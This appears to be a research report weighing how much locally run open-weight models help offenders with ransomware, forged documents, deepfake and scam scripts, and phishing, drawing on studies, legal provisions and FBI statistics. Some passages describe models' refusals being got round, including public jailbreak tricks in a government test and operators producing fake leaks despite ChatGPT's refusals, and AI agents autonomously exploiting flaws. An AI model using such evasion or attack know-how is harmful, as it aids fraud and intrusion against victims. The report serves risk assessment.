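Rented ransomware was widespread before capable open-weight chatbots existed. According to Raz and colleagues, one such service accounted for 44% of ransomware incidents worldwide in 2022. Some operators charge a subscription, and others take a share of the proceeds, so their customers may need little money to start. Criminal groups' kits have also leaked, and other offenders have built on them for free.

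A local model provides less of what an attack requires than a rented service does. Its user needs no criminal contact, but still has to assemble the program, test it, get it onto victims' machines and arrange payment. Unlike a leaked kit, a local model can explain errors and adapt code to a particular purpose. It can also write new code, whereas antivirus companies have usually studied any widely used kit.

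None of the Kent, New York or Toronto researchers gave one group a local model and another a leaked kit or rented service, so their results don't show whether a novice would do better with a local model than with ready-made malware. The kit is a strong alternative for someone who only wants standard ransomware, because it already works, while the smaller New York model produced correct encryption in one run out of eight.

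The case for uplift is stronger where an offender needs something that nobody sells, or wants to attack more victims than was previously worthwhile. Raz and colleagues report that average ransom payments exceeded $2 million by 2025, with gangs concentrating on large organisations. They calculate that one run of their prototype would cost about $0.70 at hosted-model prices, and suggest that smaller victims could therefore become profitable. But computing was probably never the main expense in attacking a small firm, and the $0.70 does not cover the work of gaining access and negotiating.

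### From working code to a completed crime

In real attacks, intruders often gain access before they use any AI. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) describes a break-in that the security firm Huntress investigated. The intruder logged in with stolen credentials, ran a script, apparently written with AI, that mapped the organisation's network, and then used ordinary cloud tools to copy data out. The script may have saved the intruder some work once inside.

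Security software is the next obstacle, and two companies that studied AI-linked malware reached different conclusions about it. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) uses data from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, and describes 405 samples with some connection to AI. Only 12 were found on customers' computers, and the company's products detected all 12. Most of the others were research prototypes, test files or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached. Some of the prototypes demanded that ransom be sent to an address from which nobody can withdraw money.

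Arctic Wolf, another security company, found 22,331 files with traces of AI in malware collections between February 2025 and February 2026. Signature-based antivirus software, which looks for known malicious code, detected nothing in 39% of them. The company linked only 1.4% to known groups and attributed most of the rest to unknown or lower-skilled authors. It concluded that AI has let more people produce working malware.

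The two findings are compatible, since Unit 42 counted what reached its customers and Arctic Wolf counted what turned up in collections. But Unit 42 searched only for exact copies of its 405 files, so it would have missed a program that a model rewrote for each victim, and its data on customers' computers ended in June 2025. Arctic Wolf's 39% may include files that did no harm. The unknown authors were not necessarily unskilled, and some files could not run because their authors had kept a model's mistakes. Many files carried DeepSeek's name, but that does not show that the authors ran the model locally. Some contained citation marks from DeepSeek's web-search mode, which suggests that they came from the hosted chatbot.

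The companies agree that security software that watches behaviour can detect malware whoever wrote it, because malware has to do something on the victim's machine, such as change files or contact the attacker. This limits the value of novel code. In Arctic Wolf's laboratory tests, its product blocked most of the samples before they ran. Both companies sell such products and have an interest in this conclusion, which is also little help to households and small businesses without them.

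Malware also has to be updated, because defenders learn to recognise it and victims' systems change. Models may help considerably with this. Unit 42 found seven versions of one ransomware program built within six days, and takes that pace as a sign of AI assistance. Unit 42's products still detected every version.

The experiments provide less evidence about collecting the money than about any other stage. A ransom note is easy to write, but an offender also has to persuade the victim to pay, and then receive and spend the money without leading investigators to them. A language model can draft the messages, but it does not supply an account that the police cannot trace or a person willing to move the money.

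### How much of an attack models now cover

Real attacks, as well as experiments, give reason to expect these obstacles to shrink. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, November 2026) reports Google's finding that state-backed groups and criminals increasingly use generative AI across their operations. Some use several cooperating AI agents to speed up multi-stage attacks. One system exploited known flaws without human input, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). Guan and colleagues cite an earlier espionage campaign in which Anthropic's hosted model carried out 80% to 90% of the work and people stepped in at only four to six decision points.

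These cases and the Toronto results indicate that models can do more than write code. They can search for a way into a computer, exploit it, correct some of their own mistakes and continue to the next machine. If a package that did all this became as easy to install as a chatbot, a novice would no longer need to understand each stage of the attack.

The people behind the real attacks were not novices, and much of the evidence concerns hosted models. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Cisco's security researchers recovered from attackers' own computers, which record the use of cloud-based AI tools. The logs show that some attackers choose these tools when they can get them, but not how many others run a model locally. Organised groups also have infrastructure, stolen credentials and ways of moving money, so automating the technical work helps them more than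 it helps someone who has none of these.

This reply relies partly on hosted models being better than local ones, and that part is likely to weaken quickly. In the experiment by Air and colleagues, an open model small enough to run on one server card outperformed the previous generation of hosted models. The argument about money should hold for longer, because a better model does not give a newcomer a safe way to receive a ransom.

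## Forged documents

A forged document has to satisfy whoever receives it, so a language model is far more useful for forging documents that people merely read than for forging those they inspect. An accounts clerk may do no more than read an invoice, but a border officer can tilt a passport under a light, read its chip and look up its number.

### What a forger needs besides text

Invoices, payslips, letters and supposed leaks are convincing mostly because of their wording and figures. Passports and driving licences have largely fixed wording, and they are credible because of how the issuer made them and the records that support them.

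| Document | What a language model can supply | What has to come from elsewhere | What can expose it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invoice | Wording and plausible items | Knowledge of the victim's suppliers, and an account to receive the money | A call to the real supplier |
| Payslip | Plausible entries and totals that add up | The employer's layout | The employer's or the tax office's records |
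| Official letter | Formal wording in the right language | Letterhead, stamp and signature | A call to the office |
| Supposed leak | The content, in an official's style | Inside knowledge and a way to publicise it | Details that contradict known facts |
| Passport or driving licence | Invented personal details | Image software, stolen details if they must match a real person, and materials for a physical copy | Security features, the chip or the issuer's records |

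A fluent writer with a genuine invoice to copy may gain little from a model except speed. Someone writing in a foreign language gains more, because the model can remove clumsy phrasing, one of the few warnings a reader gets. Fake leaks depend most on the writing, because the forger usually has no original to copy and a denial from the supposed author does not prove the document is fake, since the author of a real leak might deny it too.

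Identity documents are harder to forge because their issuers design them to resist copying. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) describes polycarbonate cards, laser-engraved portraits and inks that glitter as the card moves. The chip in a modern passport carries the issuing country's digital signature, which a forger cannot reproduce without that country's secret key. Forging a document also does not add an entry to the issuer's database.

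Remote checks are often weaker than in-person ones. A customer who opens an account online may only have to send a photograph of a document, in which case a forger does not need to make a physical card.

### When a false document is a crime

In the United States, section 1028 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to produce a false identification document "knowingly and without lawful authority". Prosecutors do not have to prove that the maker meant to deceive anyone, but they must show a federal connection, such as a document that appears to come from the federal government or an effect on interstate commerce. The maximum sentence for producing a false driving licence or birth certificate is normally 15 years. Attempts carry the same penalties as completed offences, whereas the Budapest Convention lets countries leave failed attempts to write malware unpunished.

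Possessing false documents is usually a crime only if the possessor intends, for example, to use five or more of them unlawfully or to defraud the United States with one. Possessing a false document that appears to be federal, such as a passport, is a crime even without such intent if the possessor knows it was produced without authority.

The American section also covers tools, including templates, computer files and software, that are "specifically configured or primarily used" for making identity documents, if their owner intends them for making false ones. A saved template of a driving licence could meet that test, but a general-purpose language model would not.

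A payslip is not an identification document, so section 1028 does not cover most forged payslips. It may apply if the forger uses a real person's name or Social Security number, because using another person's identifying details to commit a federal crime or a state felony is a separate offence. Other forged payslips and invoices come under general fraud laws. The section's treatment of security features also depends on whether the issuer is public or private. The Ninth Circuit's *15.5 Fraud in Connection with Identification Documents*, which gives guidance on jury instructions, notes that private financial institutions are not "issuing authorities" under the section.

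The United Kingdom's *Identity Documents Act 2010* mainly targets possession of false passports, driving licences and immigration documents. A person who has a false document and intends someone to use it to establish personal information faces up to 10 years in prison. Having one without a reasonable excuse carries up to two years, whatever the person intended. The Act also covers equipment specially designed or adapted for making false identity documents, and any software used with it.

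For other documents, British prosecutors can use the Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Forgery and Counterfeiting* lists separate offences under the Act for making, copying and using a false instrument. To commit forgery under the Act, a person must intend somebody to accept the document as genuine and act on it to their own or another person's disadvantage.

A prop passport for a film is a hard case in both countries. The American offence of production does not require intent to deceive, so a prop maker without official permission would probably have to argue that the passport does not appear to come from a real government. That is easy if the country is invented and fairly easy if "specimen" is printed across the passport, but difficult for a convincing American passport. In Britain, the prop maker lacks the improper intention needed for the 10-year offence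 but still needs a reasonable excuse for having the prop. Making a film seems a good excuse, though the Act does not define the phrase, and it becomes a weaker one if somebody takes the passport home afterwards. Someone who generated a fake licence out of curiosity and kept it would have a weaker excuse than the film company.

### What image models can forge

Vinogradov tested whether image models could produce identity documents without further training, as an unskilled person might use them. The tests covered open models, such as versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, and commercial services. Vinogradov first asked the models for whole documents, then gave them an existing document or template and asked them to change the background, portrait or text.

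Documents that the models generated from scratch were poor. Many contained unreadable characters or looked like cartoons, and several models put a bear on Californian driving licences, presumably because the state flag has one. Documents made by editing an existing one looked better at first glance, but the models blurred security patterns and distorted small lettering. When they replaced a portrait, they also altered other parts of the document. Text they added often differed from the surrounding text in font, size or colour.

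Vinogradov concluded that the models could imitate a document's general appearance but not the fine detail that a forensic examiner looks for. This was one expert's judgement of selected examples. Vinogradov gave no success rates, recruited no novices and did not test the images on working verification systems, so the study cannot show how many would have passed. Image models have continued to improve since the study appeared in January 2026, but a July survey, *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), still found that they do not produce consistently clean identity documents. It also found that image models increasingly replace specialist editing skill and leave fewer of the traces typical of cut-and-paste forgery.

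An offender may not need a document that would fool an expert. Vinogradov cites real cases, reported by the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, in which people passed identity checks with deepfake or manipulated documents. Vinogradov takes these cases as a sign that some verification systems mainly check a document's general appearance. The regulator advises institutions to check holograms and fine printing, and to compare documents with trusted records. A short video of the customer tilting the document reveals more than a single photograph, because a real hologram changes with the angle.

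### Templates and editing software

Forgers had digital tools long before they had image models. In 2000 the US Congress added the words "template, computer file, computer disc" to section 1028's definition of a document-making tool. A novice today can also buy a finished image, so the baseline for judging how much a model helps includes purchased forgeries as well as the novice's own editing skill.

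Vinogradov examined public samples from two underground services that sell images of false identity documents. One advertised its use of neural networks, and press reports described customers who had used its products to pass checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. But Vinogradov suspects that it relied mainly on templates, with AI perhaps supplying portraits and signatures. The other service's images carried traces of ordinary editing software. Advertising that mentions AI is therefore weak evidence that AI made the documents.

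Researchers who build collections of synthetic identity documents, mostly to train and test software that reads or checks such documents, divide the work in much the same way. Vinogradov describes a collection of 837,060 images whose makers kept the design of sample documents, used an image model to erase the personal details, and used ChatGPT to invent replacements. A novice could invent a name and date of birth without any model, so for a single identity document a locally run language model adds almost nothing to a template. It saves more work for someone who needs thousands of invented identities.

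### What fraudsters discuss on Dread

Discussions among fraudsters show how much attention they pay to generative AI. In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine communities on Dread, a large English-language forum on the Tor anonymity network. The posts and comments came from 50,761 accounts and date from February 2018 to January 2026. The researchers started with the main fraud community and added others its members often mentioned, but excluded general discussion areas, marketplace support channels and communities with fewer than 100 posts.

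The researchers sorted the nine communities into six stages of fraud. They then searched for 32 AI-related terms, including model names and words such as "deepfake".

| Stage | Main subject | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share of the stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | Hacking tools and malware | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
| Data acquisition | Stolen cards and personal data | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
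| Technique | Methods of fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | False documents and identity checks | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks and their defences | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Laundering the proceeds | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |
| All stages | | 373,024 | 1,102 | 0.30% |

AI was rarely discussed in any community, and 62% of the discussion took place in the single hacking community. Sundriyal and colleagues describe AI activity as negligible in the last three stages, which include identity. The identity communities did have few mentions of AI, but they are small. As a share of what their members wrote, AI came up about as often as in the communities on fraud methods, and twice as often as in those on stolen data. With only 30 mentions, small differences between these shares mean little.

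Five of the identity stage's mentions came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 25 came after it. The monthly rate rose about eightfold but stayed below one mention a month, while the rate across all stages rose twentyfold. These rates do not account for changes in forum activity. At least 19 of the 25 later mentions were in replies rather than opening posts.

Most accounts (71.6%) wrote in only one stage of the trade. The 8.8% that wrote in three or more produced 48.4% of the material, and 89 accounts, each active in all three late stages and at least one early one, produced 6.8%. Sundriyal and colleagues also conclude that the late stages share fewer accounts than chance would predict. They found 298 accounts in both identity and execution, against an expected 1,602. But their expected figures are nearly the same for large and small communities, so the calculation apparently ignored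 how popular each community was. The execution stage had only 2,065 accounts. About 14% of them also wrote in the identity communities, compared with 11% of all accounts, which does not suggest that the two groups avoid each other.

Forum discussions can show when and where a subject interested people, but not whether anyone made a document with AI or whether the document worked. A member who mentions ChatGPT may be complaining about it. Sellers have reason to keep their methods secret, and the researchers think many identity posts are listings that lead to private deals. The search also missed some discussion because its published list of terms omits newer image models such as Flux and the word "AI" by itself.

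The counts do not separate local from hosted use either. ChatGPT was the most common term, with 375 matches. Among general-purpose models, Meta's open-weight Llama and a program for running models at home both appeared more often than Claude and Gemini. So some members were at least discussing local models, though the researchers give no separate figures for them.

Official crime figures are no more specific. Sundriyal and colleagues report that the FBI received over 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud in 2025, with losses above $893 million. These figures cover AI-enabled fraud in general and do not show how much of it involved forged documents. They also depend on someone recognising that AI was involved, which is hard to tell from a well-written invoice. According to Vinogradov's summary, the Singaporean regulator warned in 2025 that criminals can use deepfakes for false documents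 and impersonation scams. The warning supports taking the risk seriously but does not establish how common such documents are.

### Fake leaks made with ChatGPT

One recent case provides better evidence of how forgers used a particular model, because the model's provider could see their requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian campaign aimed at Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the operators had ChatGPT write supposed leaks, as well as scripts for recordings. Some of this material appeared online, and at least some of the campaign's false claims became prominent enough that fact-checkers examined them and officials denied them.

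The operators did not need a local model. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but they reached it through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, and the model's refusals did not stop them from producing the fakes. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that a Russian network with possible links to the campaign had also paid for ChatGPT and Claude. Investigators did not establish whether those accounts belonged to the same operation.

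Forgery was a small part of how the operators of one influence campaign used AI. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had not caused. In the campaign's most successful deception, they said they had posed as a Peruvian education authority and persuaded schools to hold events featuring a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed one such event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to press coverage in Poland. The deception worked because schools trusted the supposed sender, and it did not depend on whether a person or an AI had written the messages.

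A local model would have given the operators more secrecy. Their use of ChatGPT helped to expose them, and OpenAI got an account of the whole campaign from their internal reports. The case does not show how many other forgers use local models. It also does not show what a novice could achieve, because these operators had the backing of an organisation that could hire researchers and place stories in the press.

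### What a forgery trial would have to measure

None of these studies is a controlled trial of forgery, so none measures uplift. A trial would randomly assign novices to groups with different tools. One group would have a search engine, templates and ordinary editing software. Each of the other groups would also have either a local language model, a local image model or a hosted service. If researchers gave all three to a single group, they could not tell whether the language model had contributed anything.

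The volunteers should forge documents from invented companies and countries, partly because a realistic passport could put the researchers in the same position as the film company. The research collection DocXPand-25k is a precedent, since professional designers drew up fictitious identity documents for it. The researchers would also have to create "genuine" versions and a mock register, so that checkers have something to compare the forgeries with.

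People who check documents for a living should then judge a mixture of genuine and forged ones without knowing which are which. If all the documents were forged, a checker who rejected everything would get a perfect score. Staff who handle loan applications should check the payslips, and trained examiners should check the identity documents, each with their usual software and the time they would normally have.

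The trial should also include every check that the document would face. Suppose half of the novices' forged payslips look right to a lender, who then calls the employers and discovers 90% of those forgeries, so 5% of the payslips succeed. If a language model raises the share that look right to 80%, the share that succeed rises to 8%. A trial that tested only appearance would show a gain of 30 percentage points, when the gain in accepted forgeries was 3. If the lender never called employers, the gain in accepted forgeries would be the full 30 points.

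## Scripts for deepfakes and scams

A scam call can depend heavily on what the caller says, because someone who hears a relative's voice begging for money may pay before checking with anybody. A lender who receives a forged payslip, by contrast, can phone the employer to check it.

### The script and the voice

The European Union's AI Act defines deepfakes as AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that could pass for genuine ones of real people or events. The definition leaves out text, so a typed message from a stranger posing as a grandson is an impersonation but not a deepfake. The program that makes the voice or face works just as well with a script written by a human as with one written by a language model.

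A language model can draft the script, translate it and supply replies during a live conversation. As with forged letters, the drafting and translation help most when the offender does not speak the victim's language well. Live replies help when a victim asks something that a fixed script does not cover. On a phone call, other software has to turn the victim's speech into text and the model's reply into speech. An offender doing this at home would need a computer that could run all these programs together without long pauses.

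Many scams that involve deepfakes still consist mostly of typed conversation. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance-baiting, in which scammers befriend or court people online for weeks and then steer them into fake investments. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job. Of the 34 insiders who discussed AI, at least three quarters described synthetic faces or voices, for instance in short video calls that reassured a victim. Even with a fake face for calls, the scammer has to keep the typed conversation convincing for weeks.

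### One speech, three uses

A deepfake video might show a finance minister recommending an investment scheme and claiming to have put personal savings into it. The same video can be legal or illegal, depending on who shows it and why.

A comedy programme that uses a deepfake script to mock a minister is unlikely to break the law in most democracies. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected a parody of a preacher that no reasonable reader would have taken as fact. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, but if the work is obviously satirical, they can do so in a way that does not spoil the joke.

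Laws differ on whether a rival party may run the video as an advertisement without disclosing that it is fake. In the EU, the party would breach Article 50 and could be fined. A 2019 Texas law makes it a crime to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to injure a candidate or influence the result. In 2025, a federal judge struck down California's broader restriction on deceptive election material on free-speech grounds.

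Sending the video to savers with a request for money is a crime almost everywhere, even where the law doesn't mention AI. In the United States, wire fraud carries up to 20 years in prison. Under Britain's Fraud Act 2006, a dishonest false statement made for gain is fraud even if nobody pays. The Act also makes it a crime to make or possess articles for use in fraud, including electronic data. A fraudster who saves a script for use in a scam could therefore be breaking the law before contacting anyone, although a comedian could lawfully keep the same file.

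Sexual deepfakes are made mainly with image models, not language models. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and federal law on child sexual abuse material covers computer-generated images that viewers could not tell from photographs of a real child. The European Commission announced that an EU ban on AI "nudification" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked, began to apply in December 2026. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) records more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. The bureau referred over 5,700 submissions that involved minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. These totals include threats to share real photographs, so they do not show how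 many cases involved deepfakes.

### Phishing emails

Researchers have tested fraudulent emails more than any other kind of scam script, usually by counting how many recipients click on a link. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (Heiding, Schneier and colleagues, 2023) found that 30% to 44% of recipients clicked a link in emails written by OpenAI's GPT, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people had written using an expert method. The gap had apparently closed a year later in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 101 people, mostly around universities, who expected marketing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reported a trial on the 7,741 employees of a German university.

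| Email | Clicks in the trial by Heiding and colleagues | Clicks in the trial by Czybik and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock email, the same for everyone | 12% | 4.1% |
| General email written by a model | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Email that a model personalised | 54% | 10.0% |
| The same, with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |
| Email by a human expert | 54% | 24.2% |

The 2024 tie between the model and the expert is weak evidence. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 28 percentage points. The expert also wrote one email for the whole group, whereas the AI system looked up each recipient. The system used hosted models, mainly Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

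The German trial is more relevant to local use because the researchers generated its personalised emails with open-weight models on their own hardware, to imitate an attacker who avoids hosted services for secrecy. But smaller models had struggled to write well-structured emails, so the researchers retrained them on examples from the hosted GPT-4o. A novice who only downloaded a model would not have had that improvement.

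Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation almost tripled the click rate. Some of that increase may reflect who received which email. The researchers sent personalised emails only to staff they had found information about online, and sent most of the generic emails to staff they had found nothing about. They also sent generic emails to about 600 staff with an online presence, who clicked at rates of 3.3% to 7.6%. Click rates in that group averaged about 5% for the human-written email and 7% for the one by GPT-4o. Staff who received personalised emails were one and a half to two times as likely to click as this group.

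Personalised emails were no more effective when the models had more information about the recipient. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on about 6% of them, half the rate of other staff. The models tended to paraphrase long profiles and stray from the details that would have made an email convincing, though people with a large online presence may also be more careful.

The university had warned its staff about a phishing exercise, which probably reduced clicks. It had also set its spam filter to let the emails through, an advantage a real offender would not have.

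Older people might be easier targets. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two seniors' groups in California, and 12 people clicked. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, had recently avoided losing money in a real scam only because his bank declined the payment. The researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison, so the 11% click rate does not measure how much AI helps scammers. Emails from Meta's models got 8 clicks out of 91 and those from DeepSeek's got none out of 40, too few clicks to rank the two companies' models. Both companies publish weights, but the models named in the study are too large for a home computer.

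All three recent trials measured what a model or expert could do, and none tested novices writing scam emails with and without a model.

### A week of conversation

A romance scam requires more trust from its victim than a scam email, which needs only one click. Gressel and colleagues recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of online relationships. For seven days, each volunteer texted with two partners, a person and an AI system presented as human. On the last day, both partners asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

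Of the 22 people who finished, the AI system persuaded 46% (about ten) and the human partners 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported more trust in the AI partner, which one called "a very good listener", and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, which makes this one of the closest comparisons with novices. But the AI system replaced the person instead of assisting one, and specialists had built it around two hosted models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the human partners suggested a puzzle app and the AI system a productivity app, and the staff had much less reason to succeed than a scammer does. Installing a free app for a new friend is also very different from handing over one's savings.

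Refusals would have done little to prevent this kind of conversation. Gressel and colleagues ran the dialogues through three widely used content filters, which flagged none of them, presumably because friendly messages look harmless one at a time. Heiding and colleagues noted in 2024 that a good phishing email differs from a legitimate one only in the sender's intentions. A provider's refusals and filters therefore do less to prevent scam scripts than malware, so, apart from secrecy, a local model has less of an advantage over a hosted one for scams than for malware.

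### Small models and political opinions

The largest experiments on persuasive text concern politics, not fraud. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. The experiments measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. This comparison shows that a model can persuade, but not that it persuades better than a novice would.

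One of the models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, has 8 billion weights and fits on an ordinary laptop. It moved opinions by about 6 points. When a second system picked the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies, the effect rose to about 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. But the researchers built that second system from GPT-4o and trained it on more than 56,000 conversations. An offender with only the small model would get roughly two thirds of GPT-4o's effect.

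Using ten times as much computing power in training was associated with a gain of 1.6 points in persuasiveness, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Later training could therefore make small models more persuasive while keeping them small enough to run on a laptop.

Telling the models about the person they were talking to added less than one point. This seems to conflict with the German phishing trial, and *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the research on personalisation as conflicting. The results may differ because a phishing email has to seem relevant before anyone will act on it, whereas the people in the political study had already agreed to talk.

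### The comparison with expert persuaders

By June 2026, AI systems were more persuasive than skilled humans in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared hosted models with several kinds of human persuader, using 18,978 conversations. Effects are in points on the same scale, but the baseline here is a chat unrelated to politics.

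| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The ordinary workers are the closest to novices, and the AI's effect was almost three times theirs. This roughly indicates how much better a novice might do by letting a strong hosted model write every message. It is an upper estimate for local models, because the study included none that fit on a home computer.

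The AI's lead disappeared when it had to write as briefly and slowly as a debater. Its normal replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. The researchers attribute most of the lead to the number of factual claims the AI could fit into a conversation, about 37 without the limits and 12 with them. A deepfake phone call imposes similar limits. At an ordinary speaking pace, 294 words take about two minutes, and few people would listen to a caller posing as their grandson for that long without interrupting. The AI's advantage over a skilled human caller would probably be smaller on the phone than in text, though the study did not test speech.

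In one of the four experiments, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the model raised about 21 pence more per person and the fundraisers about 7 pence more. It is much easier to get people to give pennies to a well-known charity than to send their savings to a stranger, but getting them to donate is closer to fraud than changing their opinions is.

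Five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is a serious weakness for a political campaign, but a fraudster only needs the victim to stay convinced until the money is sent.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were poor at telling which persuaders had made things up. Newer models do not need falsehoods to persuade. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that 95.7% of a chatbot's claims passed the accuracy threshold, and that people were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them. Earlier work cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling a message only as AI-written did not reduce its effect. A label on the fake minister's video should reduce its effect more, because viewers would learn that the minister never said the words.

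### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in 2025. They made up about 2% of the roughly one million complaints it received, according to figures from PPC Land, a trade news site. For the individual crimes below, total losses come from the FBI's report, and AI-related losses come from iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* and SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026).

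| Crime | All losses | AI-related losses | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| All reported crimes | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

In business email compromise, an offender poses as a colleague or supplier by email and diverts a payment. The crime depends on convincing text, yet its AI-related share is the lowest of the three. This may have more to do with how the FBI labels complaints than with how offenders work. The FBI applies "AI Related" when the information in a complaint contains a reference to artificial intelligence, and the victim of a normal-looking email has no reason to make one. The definition would also include someone who lost money in a fake AI company, even if people had written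 every message, which could account for some of the large figure for investment fraud. iTnews reports that the FBI itself thinks the AI figures may be too low.

The label also combines different uses of AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake profiles, cloned voices, videos and false identity documents. A cloned voice and its script would count as one loss, and victims can't tell whether the script came from a local model, a hosted one or a person.

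Older people lost $352 million to AI-related crime, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That is 39% of the AI-related total, close to their 37% share of all losses, so these figures are little evidence that AI-related scams hit older people especially hard.

Trends over several years are also hard to interpret. Complaints about phishing fell from almost 299,000 in 2023 to 192,000 in 2025, while reported losses from it rose from $19 million to $216 million. Either better-written emails or a change in what people report could explain this pattern.

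### Stock scripts and human callers

Fraudsters had good scripts before they had language models. One trafficked worker told Gressel and colleagues that the compound supplied dialogues to copy and paste, along with training in how to manipulate victims. New workers needed no experience. A novice in such an organisation already has a tested script and a supervisor, so a model's better wording may add little. A novice working alone has neither and stands to gain more.

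In the German phishing trial, the expert's emails were more than twice as effective as the local models', but each took seven minutes to research and write, or about half an hour of work per click. The models' emails cost about $0.03 each, or 30 cents per click. An offender with the skill would do better to write personally to ten valuable targets, but could not do this for thousands. At that scale, the sensible comparison is between the models' emails and the stock email, which costs nothing extra to send again. A model's advantage over the stock email is largest when the number of possible victims is limited, as in a single company, and the offender cannot simply send more emails.

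Conversations are harder to multiply than emails because each one occupies a person. Fraud by fake technical support staff and fake officials, which the FBI associates with illegal call centres, led to over 80,000 complaints and $2.9 billion in losses in 2025, more than three times the AI-related total for all crimes. Gressel and colleagues found that 87% of the staff in one compound division of about 300 people handled the opening and trust-building conversations, which were nearly all scripted text. A model could take over much of this work, but insiders told the researchers that the main reason it had not was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than a hosted model. A local model has no fee per message, but a syndicate would need enough hardware to run thousands of conversations at once.

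Senior staff handle the final stage, in which the victim pays, and insiders considered it too important to automate. Defenders can also intervene at that point. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake.

Large workforces also expose fraudsters to raids. The FBI reports about 175 arrests in joint operations against Indian call centres in 2025, and the Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* announced charges against two people and the restraint of $700 million in cryptocurrency. Gressel and colleagues expect this pressure to push syndicates towards automation, which would reduce the need to house workers. Local models would suit that purpose best because they would also leave no provider with a record of their use. But the workers who discussed AI with the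 researchers had all used ChatGPT.

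## Testing what open-weight models can do

Government institutes and AI companies have tested open-weight models much more thoroughly for hacking than for forgery or fraud. Testers can check whether a model refuses a harmful request, whether it can do the task, or what it could do after someone retrained it to cause harm. A model can refuse nearly every harmful request and still be highly capable, so a high refusal rate is poor evidence that its weights are safe to publish.

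### Refusal tests

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran two refusal tests on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when testers used publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. The model refused none of another ten tasks, which involved developing exploits (code that takes advantage of flaws in other software) but did not mention a malicious purpose.

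GLM-5.2 had apparently learned to recognise bad intentions in a request more than dangerous tasks. Refusing those tasks regardless of intent would have made it less useful to security testers.

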